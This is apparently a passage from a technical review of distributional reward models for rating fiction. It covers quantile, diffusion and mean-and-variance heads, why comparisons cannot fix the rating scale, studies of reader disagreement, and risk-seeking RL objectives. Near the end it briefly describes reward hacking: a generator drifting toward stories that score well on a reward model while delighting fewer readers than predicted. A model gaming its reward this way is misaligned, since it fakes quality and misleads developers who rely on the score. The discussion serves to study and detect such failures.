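Dorka trains on absolute ratings with the quantile loss. For a quantile level q, a prediction that is too low by some amount costs q times that amount, and a prediction that is too high costs 1 − q times it. At q = 0.8, guessing too low is four times as expensive as guessing too high. For story B, with its five 3s, two 7s and three 10s, the total loss over the ten ratings is:

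| Prediction | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 23.2 |
| 7 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 12.3 | 8.2 |

At q = 0.8, raising the prediction by one point anywhere between 7 and 10 adds 0.2 to the loss for each of the seven ratings below it and subtracts 0.8 for each of the three above. The total loss falls by 1.0, so the best prediction is 10. At q = 0.7 the increases and decreases cancel, and every prediction from 7 to 10 is equally good. This is the same ambiguity that the smallest-value convention settles by choosing 7.

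The full model has two stages. In the first, Dorka runs each response through a frozen backbone with 8 billion parameters, already trained on comparisons to score chat responses. A separate linear model then predicts each of 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, making 361 linear models in all. In the second stage, a gating network takes only the prompt as input and gives the attributes weights that sum to one. This network is trained on comparisons, with the mean of the combined distribution as each response's score.

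Five of the 19 attributes concern computer code and none concerns fiction. The gating network can change the weights from prompt to prompt, but it can't account for a quality that no attribute measures. A version for stories would need new attributes or a single overall rating.

### Crossing quantiles, noisy tails and restrictive shapes

Because each quantile has its own linear model, the predictions can contradict one another. Suppose the 80th percentile is 2 + 0.5x and the 90th is 5 + 0.2x, where x is some feature of the text. At x = 5 the predictions are 4.5 and 6. At x = 12 they are 8 and 7.4, which would mean that 80% of readers give a rating of 8 or lower but 90% give 7.4 or lower, which is impossible. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. A developer who uses only the 80th percentile may never notice it, but an upper-tail mean or a delight probability is calculated from several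 quantiles, so crossing affects it.

Sorting the predicted quantiles keeps them from crossing, and so does predicting the lowest one and adding steps that can't be negative. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) instead train a network to compute a function that is convex, or curved upward, in one of its inputs, and use its slope in that input as the quantile function. The slope never falls as the input increases, so the quantiles can't cross. A developer can also get any quantile level without retraining.

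They tested this on reward models that estimate the chance that a partly finished mathematics solution will succeed. On competition problems, accuracy fell sharply when the system used separately fitted quantiles above the 0.8 level, and fell more gently with the ordered version. Either method should cause some decline, because the system makes fewer attempts when the estimate is higher. For a 99 percent chance of at least one success, it makes seven attempts if the estimate is 50 percent, but only two if it is 90 percent. The difference between the two methods is therefore better evidence of poor tail estimates than the decline itself.

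High quantiles are hard to estimate with any head because few ratings lie near them. If ratings are normally distributed, estimating the 80th percentile as precisely as the mean takes about twice as many ratings, and estimating the 95th takes about four and a half times as many. Dorka's grid of quantiles stops at 0.95, so it doesn't cover the most enthusiastic 5 percent of readers.

A mean-and-variance head avoids crossing, but it can only predict a single symmetric peak. Even with story B's exact mean of 5.9 and standard deviation of 3.08, it puts the peak near 6, a rating that no reader gave. It predicts an 80th percentile of 8.5 instead of the true 10, and a 16 percent chance of a rating of 9 or more instead of 30 percent.

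The normal shape also leaves little choice between training scores, because every upper quantile equals μ + zσ with a fixed z (0.84 for the 80th percentile), and every upper-tail mean has the same form with a larger multiplier. Both are therefore variance-adjusted scores, so they too can rise when low ratings get lower. If story B's 3s become 1s, the predicted 80th percentile falls, but the predicted 90th, where z is 1.28, rises.

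For fiction rated in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the first design to try is probably a categorical head that predicts a probability for each of the ten possible ratings. It can't produce crossing quantiles and can represent any number of peaks, though its estimates of rare ratings would still be noisy. Wang and colleagues criticize categorical heads for coarse bins, which is a fair objection when scores are continuous but doesn't apply here because each possible rating has its own bin.

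### Combining attributes

Dorka combines the attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles at each level, with weights from the gating network. The paper's diagram labels the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles is a different operation from mixing distributions.

Suppose two attributes have equal weight. Half the ratings for the first are 0 and half are 1, while every rating for the second is 0.5. The first attribute's quantiles are 0 below the median and 1 above it, so averaging them with the second's gives 0.25 or 0.75, each with a probability of one half. A mixture picks one of the attributes at random and draws a rating from it, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. Both methods give a mean of 0.5, but the 80th percentile is 0.75 with quantile averaging and 1 with the mixture.

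For a story, a developer wants the spread of readers' *overall* ratings, and neither quite gives that. If each reader's overall rating is a weighted average of their attribute ratings, averaging quantiles gives the right answer only when the same readers are at the top for every attribute. Suppose half of readers rate the plot 0 and half rate it 1, the prose ratings split the same way, and the two attributes have equal weight. If the readers who like the plot also like the prose, overall ratings are 0 or 1, as the averaged quantiles predict. But if the readers who like the plot are the ones who dislike the prose, everyone's overall rating is 0.5, while the averaged quantiles are still 0 and 1. Averaged quantiles describe the widest spread that the attribute ratings allow, so they can make a story look more divisive than it is.

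Training would not reveal the error, because the gating network learns only from the mean, which is the same under all these ways of combining attributes. Asking readers for one overall rating and predicting its distribution directly avoids the problem.

### Drawing ratings from a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues don't choose a shape for the distribution in advance. Their head produces ratings much as an image generator produces pictures, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In training, the procedure takes a labelled rating r and blends it with random noise ε:

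noisy rating = √a · r + √(1 − a) · ε

where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the rating survives. The head receives the noisy rating, the noise level and the backbone's features, and it learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error. Where a response has labels for only some attributes, the loss ignores the others. To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Doing this 32 times gives 32 sample ratings.

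The head has about 12 million parameters, compared with 7.5 billion in the frozen backbone, and the multi-attribute version took a little over one GPU-hour to train. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for an ordinary reward model on the same backbone and 48 for Dorka's model. Going from 1 sample to 32 adds only about a millisecond because the samples run in parallel, so a developer could use the larger number of samples that a high quantile requires.

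The samples do depend heavily on settings. One of these, guidance, exaggerates the effect of the text:

predicted noise = prediction without the text + ω · (prediction with the text − prediction without it)

Setting ω = 1 leaves what the head learned unaltered. On RewardBench v2, a test of whether reward models pick the best response, the multi-attribute version scored 57.6 at ω = 1, 65.6 at ω = 7 and 57.6 again at ω = 14. The score fell from 65.6 with ten denoising steps to 51.3 with 50 and 49.4 with 100, even though more, smaller steps should follow the intended path more closely. Wang and colleagues use ω = 7 and ten steps because those settings rank responses best. There is no reason to expect the same settings to reproduce the spread of the training labels, so anyone who wants to use an upper quantile of the samples would need to retune them.

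Evidence on stability is incomplete. When one trained model was sampled with ten different random seeds, its average score over six benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, but that test doesn't cover differences between training runs. In the architecture search, the best scores on RewardBench v2 ranged from 54.8 to 62.9 depending on the head's size and noise schedule, with no clear trend by size.

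A second version learns from comparisons. Since these have no ratings, Wang and colleagues assign a rating of +0.5 to the winner of each pair and −0.5 to the loser. The predicted spread then reflects wins and losses rather than differences in readers' ratings. If the features don't show whether a response won or lost, the denoising loss trains the head to put a peak at each of the two values. A story that every reader finds middling, and that wins half its comparisons, would therefore look like one that splits its readers.

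This version also has a Bradley–Terry penalty, which pushes the other way. The penalty averages the loss over individual estimates, and Wang and colleagues show that this average is an upper bound on the loss for the distributions as a whole. A spread of estimates can score better than a tie on one loss and worse on the other. If the winner's lead is +2 in 60 percent of draws and −2 in the rest, the whole-distribution loss is 0.55 and the averaged loss is 0.93, while two responses that always tie have a loss of 0.69 on both. Training on the averaged loss can therefore suppress spread that the data support.

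### One rating per work

The quantile and denoising losses both work when each response has a single rating, because the model pools responses with similar features. But pooling can make differences between stories look like disagreement among readers, which is a serious problem. Suppose ten different stories have the same features, and one reader rates each of them: three 10s, two 7s and five 3s. The losses are identical to those for story B, so the head learns B's quantiles for all ten. Yet readers might agree completely about each story. Perhaps three are superb and five are poor, and the backbone can't tell which.

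The predicted spread then combines reader disagreement, careless ratings and the reward model's inability to distinguish good stories from poor ones. A generator trained on the 80th percentile would get the full reward for a poor story that resembles excellent ones.

A second reader's rating of each story would distinguish the two situations. If readers agree, the ratings in each pair match. If every story is like B, half the squared difference between the two ratings averages 9.5, the variance of B's ratings. Two readers per story are enough to check whether the predicted spreads are about the right size on average, but they are too few to identify which stories are divisive, and they can't separate taste from mood.

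The training data for these models lack repeated ratings of the same work by different people, so the models did not learn the spread they predict from such ratings. Dorka uses one value per attribute for each response and leaves conflicting labels for the same response to future work. About 520,000 of the roughly 585,000 examples in the eight datasets the paper lists come from collections that language models scored, rather than people. Wang and colleagues train their multi-attribute version on the same collection of datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues use one label per comparison, and they had a language model relabel half of them.

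### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, state the difficulty for the mean-and-variance head. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant c. The chance that a beats b becomes

Φ( (cμₐ − cμ_b) / √(c²σₐ² + c²σ_b²) ) = Φ( c(μₐ − μ_b) / (c√(σₐ² + σ_b²)) )

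Rescaling the values by a constant leaves every choice probability the same because the constant cancels. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer therefore can't use comparisons to tell the original values from the rescaled ones, however many they collect.

Some training scores are still usable despite this ambiguity. Given the means and standard deviations of stories A and B, the formula gives A a 57.6 percent chance of winning. Doubling all four numbers doesn't change that chance or the stories' ranking by any upper quantile, since μ + zσ doubles for both.

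Doubling can reverse the order of A and B under other scores. With a bar of 9, the predicted delight probability is close to 0 for A and 0.16 for B. After doubling, with the same bar, it is nearly 1 for A and 0.68 for B. The exponential-utility score with β = 0.1 is higher for A before doubling and for B afterward, because the means double but the variances quadruple. If a developer uses either score with a comparison-trained head, the ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary scale. Scale is also a practical problem for an upper quantile, because doubling the scores halves the effective strength of the KL penalty unless the training method rescales them, as GRPO does.

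Without the assumption of normal ratings, comparisons can't always determine even which of two works has the higher average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. In their example, everyone rates work a at 0. In one case, half the readers rate work b at 3 and half at −1. In another, half rate it 1 and half −3. Readers split evenly between a and b in both cases, but b's average is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The comparisons don't show *how much* each side likes or dislikes b, which a developer looking for delighted readers needs to know. The categorical head has the same problem. Its loss depends only on which value is higher, so any other increasing set of values would fit just as well as the evenly spaced ones.

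### Two thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual responses: whether the rating reaches a low bar t₁ and whether it reaches a high bar t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes. Under the normal model,

q₁ = Φ( (μ − t₁) / σ ) and q₂ = Φ( (μ − t₂) / σ )

Applying the inverse of Φ to each gives z₁ = (μ − t₁)/σ and z₂ = (μ − t₂)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes μ:

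σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then μ = t₁ + σz₁

Suppose 70 percent of readers give a story at least 5 and 20 percent give it at least 9. Then z₁ is 0.52 and z₂ is −0.84, so σ is about 2.9 and μ is about 6.5. Fang and colleagues train one model on the comparisons and threshold labels together, with a weight of 0.1 on the threshold part, instead of solving the equations for each story. Their error bound depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so having many comparisons can't make up for having too few threshold labels.

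If the bars are close together, the second label adds little, and if they are extreme, nearly every answer is the same. With bars at 5 and 9, for example, every rating of Story A clears the first bar and none clears the second, so its mean could be anywhere between them.

Story B's ratings aren't normally distributed, so estimates that assume they are depend on the thresholds chosen. Half its readers rate it 5 or higher and 30 percent rate it 9 or higher, which gives an estimated mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 7.6. Moving the thresholds to 6 and 8 leaves both percentages unchanged but gives an estimated mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 3.8. The true values are 5.9 and 3.1. Two thresholds identify the mean and standard deviation only if ratings are normally distributed, which they often won't be for divisive works.

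The high-bar probability q₂ is a delight probability. If a developer can ask readers whether a story reaches a fixed high bar, a model can learn to directly predict the share who say yes, without assuming a normal distribution or using comparisons. Each answer is one training label. When delight probability is the training score, this is simpler than estimating μ and σ and calculating the share from them.

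In simulations with known means and standard deviations, the two-threshold model recovered both, while the version trained only on comparisons did not. The simulations drew each threshold label at random from the response's true distribution, as if it came from a randomly chosen reader.

For the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues used a different kind of label. They took scores from one existing reward model or one language-model judge and set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. A single judge's score is either above a bar or below it, so these labels contain no reader disagreement. The σ learned from them reflects how poorly the model predicts the judge, which is closer to model uncertainty than to reader disagreement. Disagreement enters only through the comparisons, some of which have votes from several people, but the data preparation discards every pair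 with tied votes.

Thresholds nonetheless improve accuracy considerably in some cases. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone and 8,000 training comparisons from a dataset with several annotators per pair, the plain mean-and-variance head scored 73.2 percent on the original RewardBench, while the threshold versions scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. On a separate test of human preferences, one threshold version scored 58.2 percent, compared with 57.7 for the plain head and 59.3 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone and a different dataset, the plain head scored 88.2 percent on RewardBench and the threshold versions scored between 87.6 and 88.8.

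Fang and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing the scale, but the threshold models may also have learned from a stronger judge through their labels. One source of those labels, the reward model Skywork, scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench by itself, and none of the competing models had access to its judgments. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would help separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies to another result, in which generators trained against the threshold models kept improving or held steady, while those trained against the plain mean-and-variance head soon got worse. A third reward model, rather than people, judged the outputs in that test.

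### What benchmark accuracy measures

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model gives the best of several responses the highest score. On the original RewardBench, Dorka's quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. The backbone's own Bradley–Terry score reached 83.6, so ArmoRM achieved most of the improvement without quantiles. The quantile model did better than ArmoRM on chat and reasoning and slightly worse on safety (91.1 against 92.2).

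Wang and colleagues report newer results from five benchmarks that yield six scores. The last column below leaves out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Output | RewardBench v2 | RMB | Average of six | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | one number per attribute | 66.5 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| FsfairX, 8B (the diffusion models' backbone) | one number | 62.9 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
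| Quantile model, 8B | quantiles | 70.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| URM, 8B | mean and variance | 73.9 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, multi-attribute, 8B | samples | 65.6 | 78.0 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion, comparisons, 8B | samples | 65.7 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | one number | 78.2 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The multi-attribute diffusion model leads the quantile model by 2.1 points on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to the head because they say the data and backbone match, but the diffusion model uses Llama 3 and the quantile model uses the newer Llama 3.1. Without the RMB benchmark, the quantile model is ahead. The diffusion head's architecture was chosen using RewardBench v2, so its score there isn't an independent test. Skywork-V2, which outputs a single number but was trained on far more data, scores more than ten points higher than every distributional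 model in the table.

These figures are nearly irrelevant to a developer who wants to use the spread, because each distributional model answers a benchmark question by reducing its predictions to means and picking the response with the highest one. A model could predict that all ten readers would give story B exactly 5.9, or predict a sharp split over story A that doesn't exist, and its standard scores would not change as long as the means stayed the same. Judging the predicted spread requires comparing it with several people's ratings of the same work.

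## Tests of predicted spread against human ratings

A distributional reward model is useful only if readers disagree more about some works than others and it can predict from the text which ones. Published studies show how much readers disagree about creative writing, but most direct tests of whether models can predict disagreement use chat responses and offensive language, so they are only indirect evidence about stories.

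### How much readers disagree

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, collected published measurements of human agreement on hundreds of qualities of writing. A language-model agent ran the searches, and a second pass checked each statistic against the original paper. Most of the figures are one of two coefficients. Kappa compares how often people give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

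κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two ratings, so α is roughly the share of the variance that comes from differences between works. An α of 0.12 then means that about 88 percent of the variance comes from people rating the same work differently.

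| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Funniness of short texts | crowd, about 20 per text, 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 |
| Funniness of Spanish tweets | crowd, 27,282 tweets | α = 0.16 |
| Funniness of short texts | 7 joke writers, 80 texts | α = 0.40 |
| Originality of jokes | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | κ = 0.19 |
| Suspense, sentence by sentence | 5 readers, 200 stories | α = 0.52 to 0.57 |
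| Better of two prose excerpts | readers with graduate training in writing | κ = 0.41 to 0.67 |
| Better of two prose excerpts | lay readers | κ = 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Pass-or-fail tests of story craft | 3 experts per story, 48 stories | κ = 0.27 to 0.66 |

Two readers choosing between two excerpts would agree about 50 percent of the time by chance. The kappas for lay readers therefore mean that two of them pick the same excerpt 54 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 84 percent for trained readers. A developer who hires only trained readers will probably see less disagreement than there would be among the general public.

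The α of 0.12 for short texts comes from a large humor dataset rated by 1,821 annotators and described in *Don't Take it Personally* (2022). Annotators rated a text's funniness from 1 to 5 only if they thought it was meant to be funny, so the ratings leave out people who saw no joke. According to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), the jokes' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.56. Combined with an α of 0.12 and about 20 ratings per text, this implies that ratings of a single joke have a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, more than twice that of the averages.

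People agree much more on whether something is a joke than on how funny it is. In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017), agreement (α) on whether a tweet was humorous was 0.57. Among the eleven annotators who had each labeled more than a thousand tweets, it was 0.63 on that question and 0.26 on funniness.

A low coefficient doesn't always mean that works divide their readers. If two people rank ten stories in the same order but one always gives three points less, α drops even though they have the same taste. It also drops when the works are all about equally good, because little variance between works remains. High coefficients can mislead too. Spangher and colleagues list an α of 0.83 for ten poets rating the creativity of poems, but that is the reliability of the ten poets' *average*. The standard conversion, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the agreement between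 single poets:

0.83 / (10 − 9 · 0.83) ≈ 0.33

These coefficients also average over all the works in a study, so they don't show whether the spread differs from one work to another. If every joke's ratings had the same standard deviation and the same shape, ranking jokes by an upper quantile would give the same order as ranking them by the mean, and predicting the spread would add nothing. The spread does differ between at least some works. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), a competition on humor in edited news headlines, describes two versions of a headline that differ by one word. The judges' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 for the version with "pennies" and 0.9 for the one with "puppies". Estimating the mean rating of the "puppies" version with the same precision would take about five times as many judges.

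### Chat responses with repeated ratings

Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion reward model on HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a set of chat responses that several people each rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43 percent of responses had ratings that spanned at least two points, and 24 percent received both low and high ratings.

For each response, Wang and colleagues compared the model's sample ratings with the human ratings using three measures. The earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein distance) is the average number of points by which ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. The L1 distance adds up the differences in probability at each rating, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how little the distributions overlap, but neither depends on how far apart the ratings are. The simplest baseline predicts the same overall distribution for every response.

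| Prediction | Attribute | Earth mover's distance | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | helpfulness | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Same distribution for all | helpfulness | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Diffusion model | correctness | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Same distribution for all | correctness | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model does best on all three measures for helpfulness but on only one for correctness. These results don't establish that it predicts disagreement among raters, because a model that roughly predicts each response's average rating can beat a constant guess even if its spread is uninformative. None of the competitors predicted a separate average for each response while using the same spread for all of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spread.

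Part of the remaining distance is sampling noise. If readers of a response split evenly between ratings of 1 and 3, and a model predicts exactly that, its earth mover's distance from a sample of four or five human ratings would still average about 0.38, because such a small sample seldom splits evenly.

Wang and colleagues also checked how often the model's samples formed separate peaks. For helpfulness, this happened more often when people disagreed more: for 38 percent of responses whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 55 percent of those with a wider range, and 63 percent of those with both low and high ratings. Given these rates and the share of each kind of response, a prediction with several peaks raises the chance that people gave both low and high ratings from 24 percent to about 34 percent, so a developer who used such predictions to find divisive responses would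 be wrong about two times in three.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the spread more directly and got worse results. They asked language models what share of annotators would give a particular yes-or-no label, then correlated the variance implied by that share with the variance of the human labels. On 1,000 randomly chosen preference judgments from HelpSteer2, each with more than three annotations, the best correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in variance. Two smaller models they fine-tuned on human labels reached only 0.003 and 0.02. However, one of the fine-tuned models reached 0.55 on hate speech and 0.53 on negative emotions, so some kinds of disagreement are much easier to predict from text than others.

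Ni and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on 200 preference judgments with strong disagreement, and its predicted share was off by 0.094 on average. This result looks better than it is because they had selected cases in which the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. A model that always predicted an even split would never be off by more than 0.17 on these cases.

They also compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers to counterparts trained on human preferences. Where people disagreed strongly, the reasoning models did better in only 18 percent of matched comparisons. In a sample of cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart gave different predictions, R1 usually reasoned as if every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

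In 95 percent of comparisons, asking a model to state the share of annotators who would give each answer produced a better correlation with human variance than sampling ten answers and counting them. Running a language-model judge several times on a story is therefore a poor way to estimate how much readers will disagree about it.

### Earth mover's distance and the Opposition Index

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict the distribution of ratings for potentially offensive text. They used categorical heads and compared several training losses, including one based on the earth mover's distance:

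distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over the ratings k

where F(k) and G(k) are the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below k. If every reader gives a story 4 out of 5, predicting 5 for everyone costs 1 and predicting 1 for everyone costs 3. A loss that treats the ratings as unordered categories would count both predictions as equally wrong.

| Dataset | Ratings per item | Scale | Earth mover's loss | Unordered loss | Predicting variance directly |
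|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | about 4 | 3 points | 0.393 | 0.372 | 0.389 |
| Hate speech | about 11 | 3 points | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.424 |
| Toxicity | about 5 | 5 points | 0.307 | 0.298 | 0.308 |

The last three columns give the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance. The choice of loss has little effect on this correlation, which is about 0.01 to 0.02 higher with an earth mover's loss than with the unordered one.

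Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations can go. Suppose, for example, that ratings are normally distributed and that the true variances of different texts have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. Predictions that matched every true variance exactly would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.53 with variances estimated from five ratings, and about 0.71 with variances estimated from eleven. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 are therefore less weak than they look, though they still leave much of the real disagreement unpredicted.

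Variance does not distinguish two opposing camps from a broad scatter of opinions. For that, Zhang and Çöltekin propose the Opposition Index:

index = 2 · min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) · (1 − share of middle ratings)

On the ten-point scale used for stories A and B, ratings of 1 to 4 could count as low, 5 and 6 as middle, and 7 to 10 as high. Story B has five 3s and five ratings of 7 or more, so its index is 1, the maximum. Story A has no low ratings, so its index is 0.

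The models could distinguish texts with no opposition from texts with a moderate amount, but when the observed index was close to 1, they predicted only about 0.4. With no middle ratings, an index of 0.4 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20, so a reward model with the same weakness would treat a story that splits readers evenly as one that most readers agree on. A training score that uses the predicted spread would then reward or penalize the most divisive works too little.

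Some of this underestimation is reasonable. A text that 80 percent of people find offensive will still split four raters two against two about 15 percent of the time, so some texts with an observed index of 1 have evenly split ratings only by chance. Zhang and Çöltekin mention this noise, along with the rarity of extreme cases in the training data and differences between annotators that can't be inferred from the text. Such differences could matter a great deal for fiction, where a reader's taste for a genre may affect the rating more than the text itself does.

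### Single scores on open-ended prompts

The data closest to creative writing come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 50 open-ended prompts from a collection in which 58 percent of requests are for creative content, and gathered 15 model responses to each. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the average human rating with scores from six leading reward models, four language-model judges, and 56 language models. For the 56 language models, the score was how probable the response was under the model.

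All three kinds of score tracked human averages less well on the responses that raters disagreed about most. This suggests that ordinary reward models are least reliable on the works where a distributional model might help. The study doesn't show that a distributional model would do better, because it tested only single scores.

The drop may also be partly a statistical artifact. Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when people spread their ratings evenly over all five values. Such ratings average 3, so the responses with the most disagreement tend to have similar averages. Any score will correlate less well with averages that barely differ. The groups are also small, with 15 responses in the top 2 percent and 120 in the top 16 percent.

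The dataset could still support a better test. It has 25 ratings per response, so a researcher could give some of them to a reward model and check its predicted distribution against the rest.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose a large audience would rate story B in the same proportions as its ten readers: 50 percent 3s, 20 percent 7s and 30 percent 10s. Its delight probability with a bar of 9 is then 0.3, and an estimate from n readers has a standard error of

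√(0.3 · 0.7 / n)

| Readers | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the delight probability | Chance of getting an 80th percentile below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.065 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.046 | 2% |

A sample of five readers has a 17 percent chance of including no enthusiasts. Comparing stories takes far more readers than describing one. A study needs about 290 readers per story to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between delight probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 at the usual 5 percent significance level.

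Upper quantiles are even harder to estimate on a coarse scale, because an estimate that isn't exactly right is off by at least a full point. With five readers, the 80th percentile is the second-highest rating. For story B, that rating is 10 in 47 percent of samples, 7 in 34 percent and 3 in 19 percent. The problem is worst for stories near a boundary. If 21 percent of readers give a story 10 and the rest give it 7 or less, its 80th percentile is 10. If only 19 percent give it 10, its 80th percentile is at most 7, although the two audiences are almost identical. Telling 19 percent from 21 percent, by the same standard as before, would take more than 6,000 readers per story. Quantiles can also hide large differences. A story that 25 percent of readers rate 10 has the same 80th percentile as one that 75 percent rate 10, and such ties are more common on a five-point scale. For a test on whole-number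 ratings, the share of readers who rate a story above a set threshold is a better target than a quantile.

Checking a reward model's predictions on average takes far fewer ratings per story than checking each story's prediction separately. Suppose the model predicts a delight probability of about 0.3 for 200 different stories. Five readers per story give 1,000 ratings, enough to check whether about 30 percent reach the bar, with a standard error of about 0.015. This tests calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A model can pass by predicting the overall share for every story, so researchers also need to compare its prediction errors on held-out ratings with those of another model, preferably one that predicts each story's average but gives every story the same spread.

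### Existing works and works written to score well

A reward model that is calibrated on existing works can still be inaccurate on the works a generator produces in training. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 probability of delight for two kinds of story that are equally common in the test set. If one kind delights 90 percent of readers and the other 30 percent, the model is perfectly calibrated over the two kinds combined. But if the second kind is easier to generate, the generator may produce only that kind, and it will keep scoring 0.6 while delighting half as many readers as predicted. Reward hacking makes such errors more likely in the generator's output than in a random sample.

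None of the tests above could detect this, since they all use a fixed collection of texts. Detecting it would require new readers to rate the generator's own outputs at several points during training. Wang and colleagues trained a chat model against their reward model, and it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for a model trained on the single score from the same backbone. MT-Bench measures the quality of the answers, so these results don't show whether the predicted ratings still matched those people would have given.

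## Training experiments in mathematics and code

Most experiments with risk-seeking training use mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can score the outputs easily and reliably. Each output gets one score instead of differing scores from several readers, so the objectives act on the output-score distribution, which is the spread of scores across a generator's attempts at one prompt. The results are evidence about whether risk-seeking training works and how stable it is, but not about rewarding works that divide readers.

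### The exponential-utility gradient

RS-GRPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces the mean score in GRPO with the exponential-utility score of a generator's outputs:

J = (1/β) · ln E[exp(β · s(y))]

Here s(y) is the score of output y, and E averages over outputs instead of readers. Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the generator raises J fastest. For any function f, a standard identity gives

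∇E[f(y)] = E[f(y) · ∇ ln π(y)]

where ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable. Setting f to exp(βs) and differentiating the logarithm gives

∇J = (1/β) · E[exp(βs(y)) · ∇ ln π(y)] / E[exp(βs)]

The average of ∇ ln π(y) over the generator's own outputs is zero, so subtracting the constant 1/β from its multiplier leaves the gradient unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy. The multiplier is then the advantage:

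advantage = (1/β) · ( exp(βs(y)) / E[exp(βs)] − 1 )

As β approaches zero, this becomes the score minus the mean. In practice, RS-GRPO replaces E with the group's average and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the mean objective, their advantages are −0.35, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.35. Under the exponential-utility objective with β = 4, they are about −0.21, −0.12, −0.06 and +0.39. An output gets a positive advantage only if it scores above the group's exponential-utility score, which is 0.67 at β = 4, compared with a mean of 0.55. The third output's advantage becomes negative once β exceeds about 1.6. In a group of stories, training with β = 4 would make a draft that is slightly better than average less probable, which might suit a developer who wants to move a model away from competent but ordinary fiction.

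### Escaping a safe choice

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The best action had a reward of 1.0, but training started with nearly all the probability on a lower peak with a reward of 0.6. The learner stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more.

A smaller example shows why training on the mean can get stuck. Suppose a generator writes a formula story that scores 0.6 in 90 percent of its attempts, a failed story that scores 0 in 9 percent, and a superb story that scores 1 in 1 percent. The superb story has an advantage of 0.45 and the formula story only 0.05, but the formula story appears 90 times as often, so it gets ten times the total push. In an idealized learner with one adjustable number per story, the superb story becomes less probable. This still happens at β = 2, but at β = 4 the two pushes are almost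 equal and the superb story becomes more probable.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the best action becomes more probable whenever β exceeds ln(1/p)/Δ, where p is that action's probability and Δ is its lead over the next best. This threshold is about 11.5 for the three stories, so the guarantee is conservative. The proof also assumes exact averages over all outputs. A story with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 15 percent of groups of 16 drafts, and training can't reward it in the other groups, whatever the value of β.

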